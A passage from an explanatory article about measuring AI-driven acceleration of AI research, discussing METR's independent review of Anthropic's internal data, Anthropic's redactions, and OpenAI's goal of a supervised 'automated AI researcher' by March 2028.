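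Outside verification would help make these figures more accurate, but it wouldn't help in choosing a definition. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such metrics. METR has already completed a separate review. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR examined about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier.

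That estimate is about speed, so it doesn't confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work. Readers also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

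OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can work "under human supervision". If a question resolves YES when OpenAI announces that it has built one, even an accurate announcement might not show that the system can do research unsupervised.
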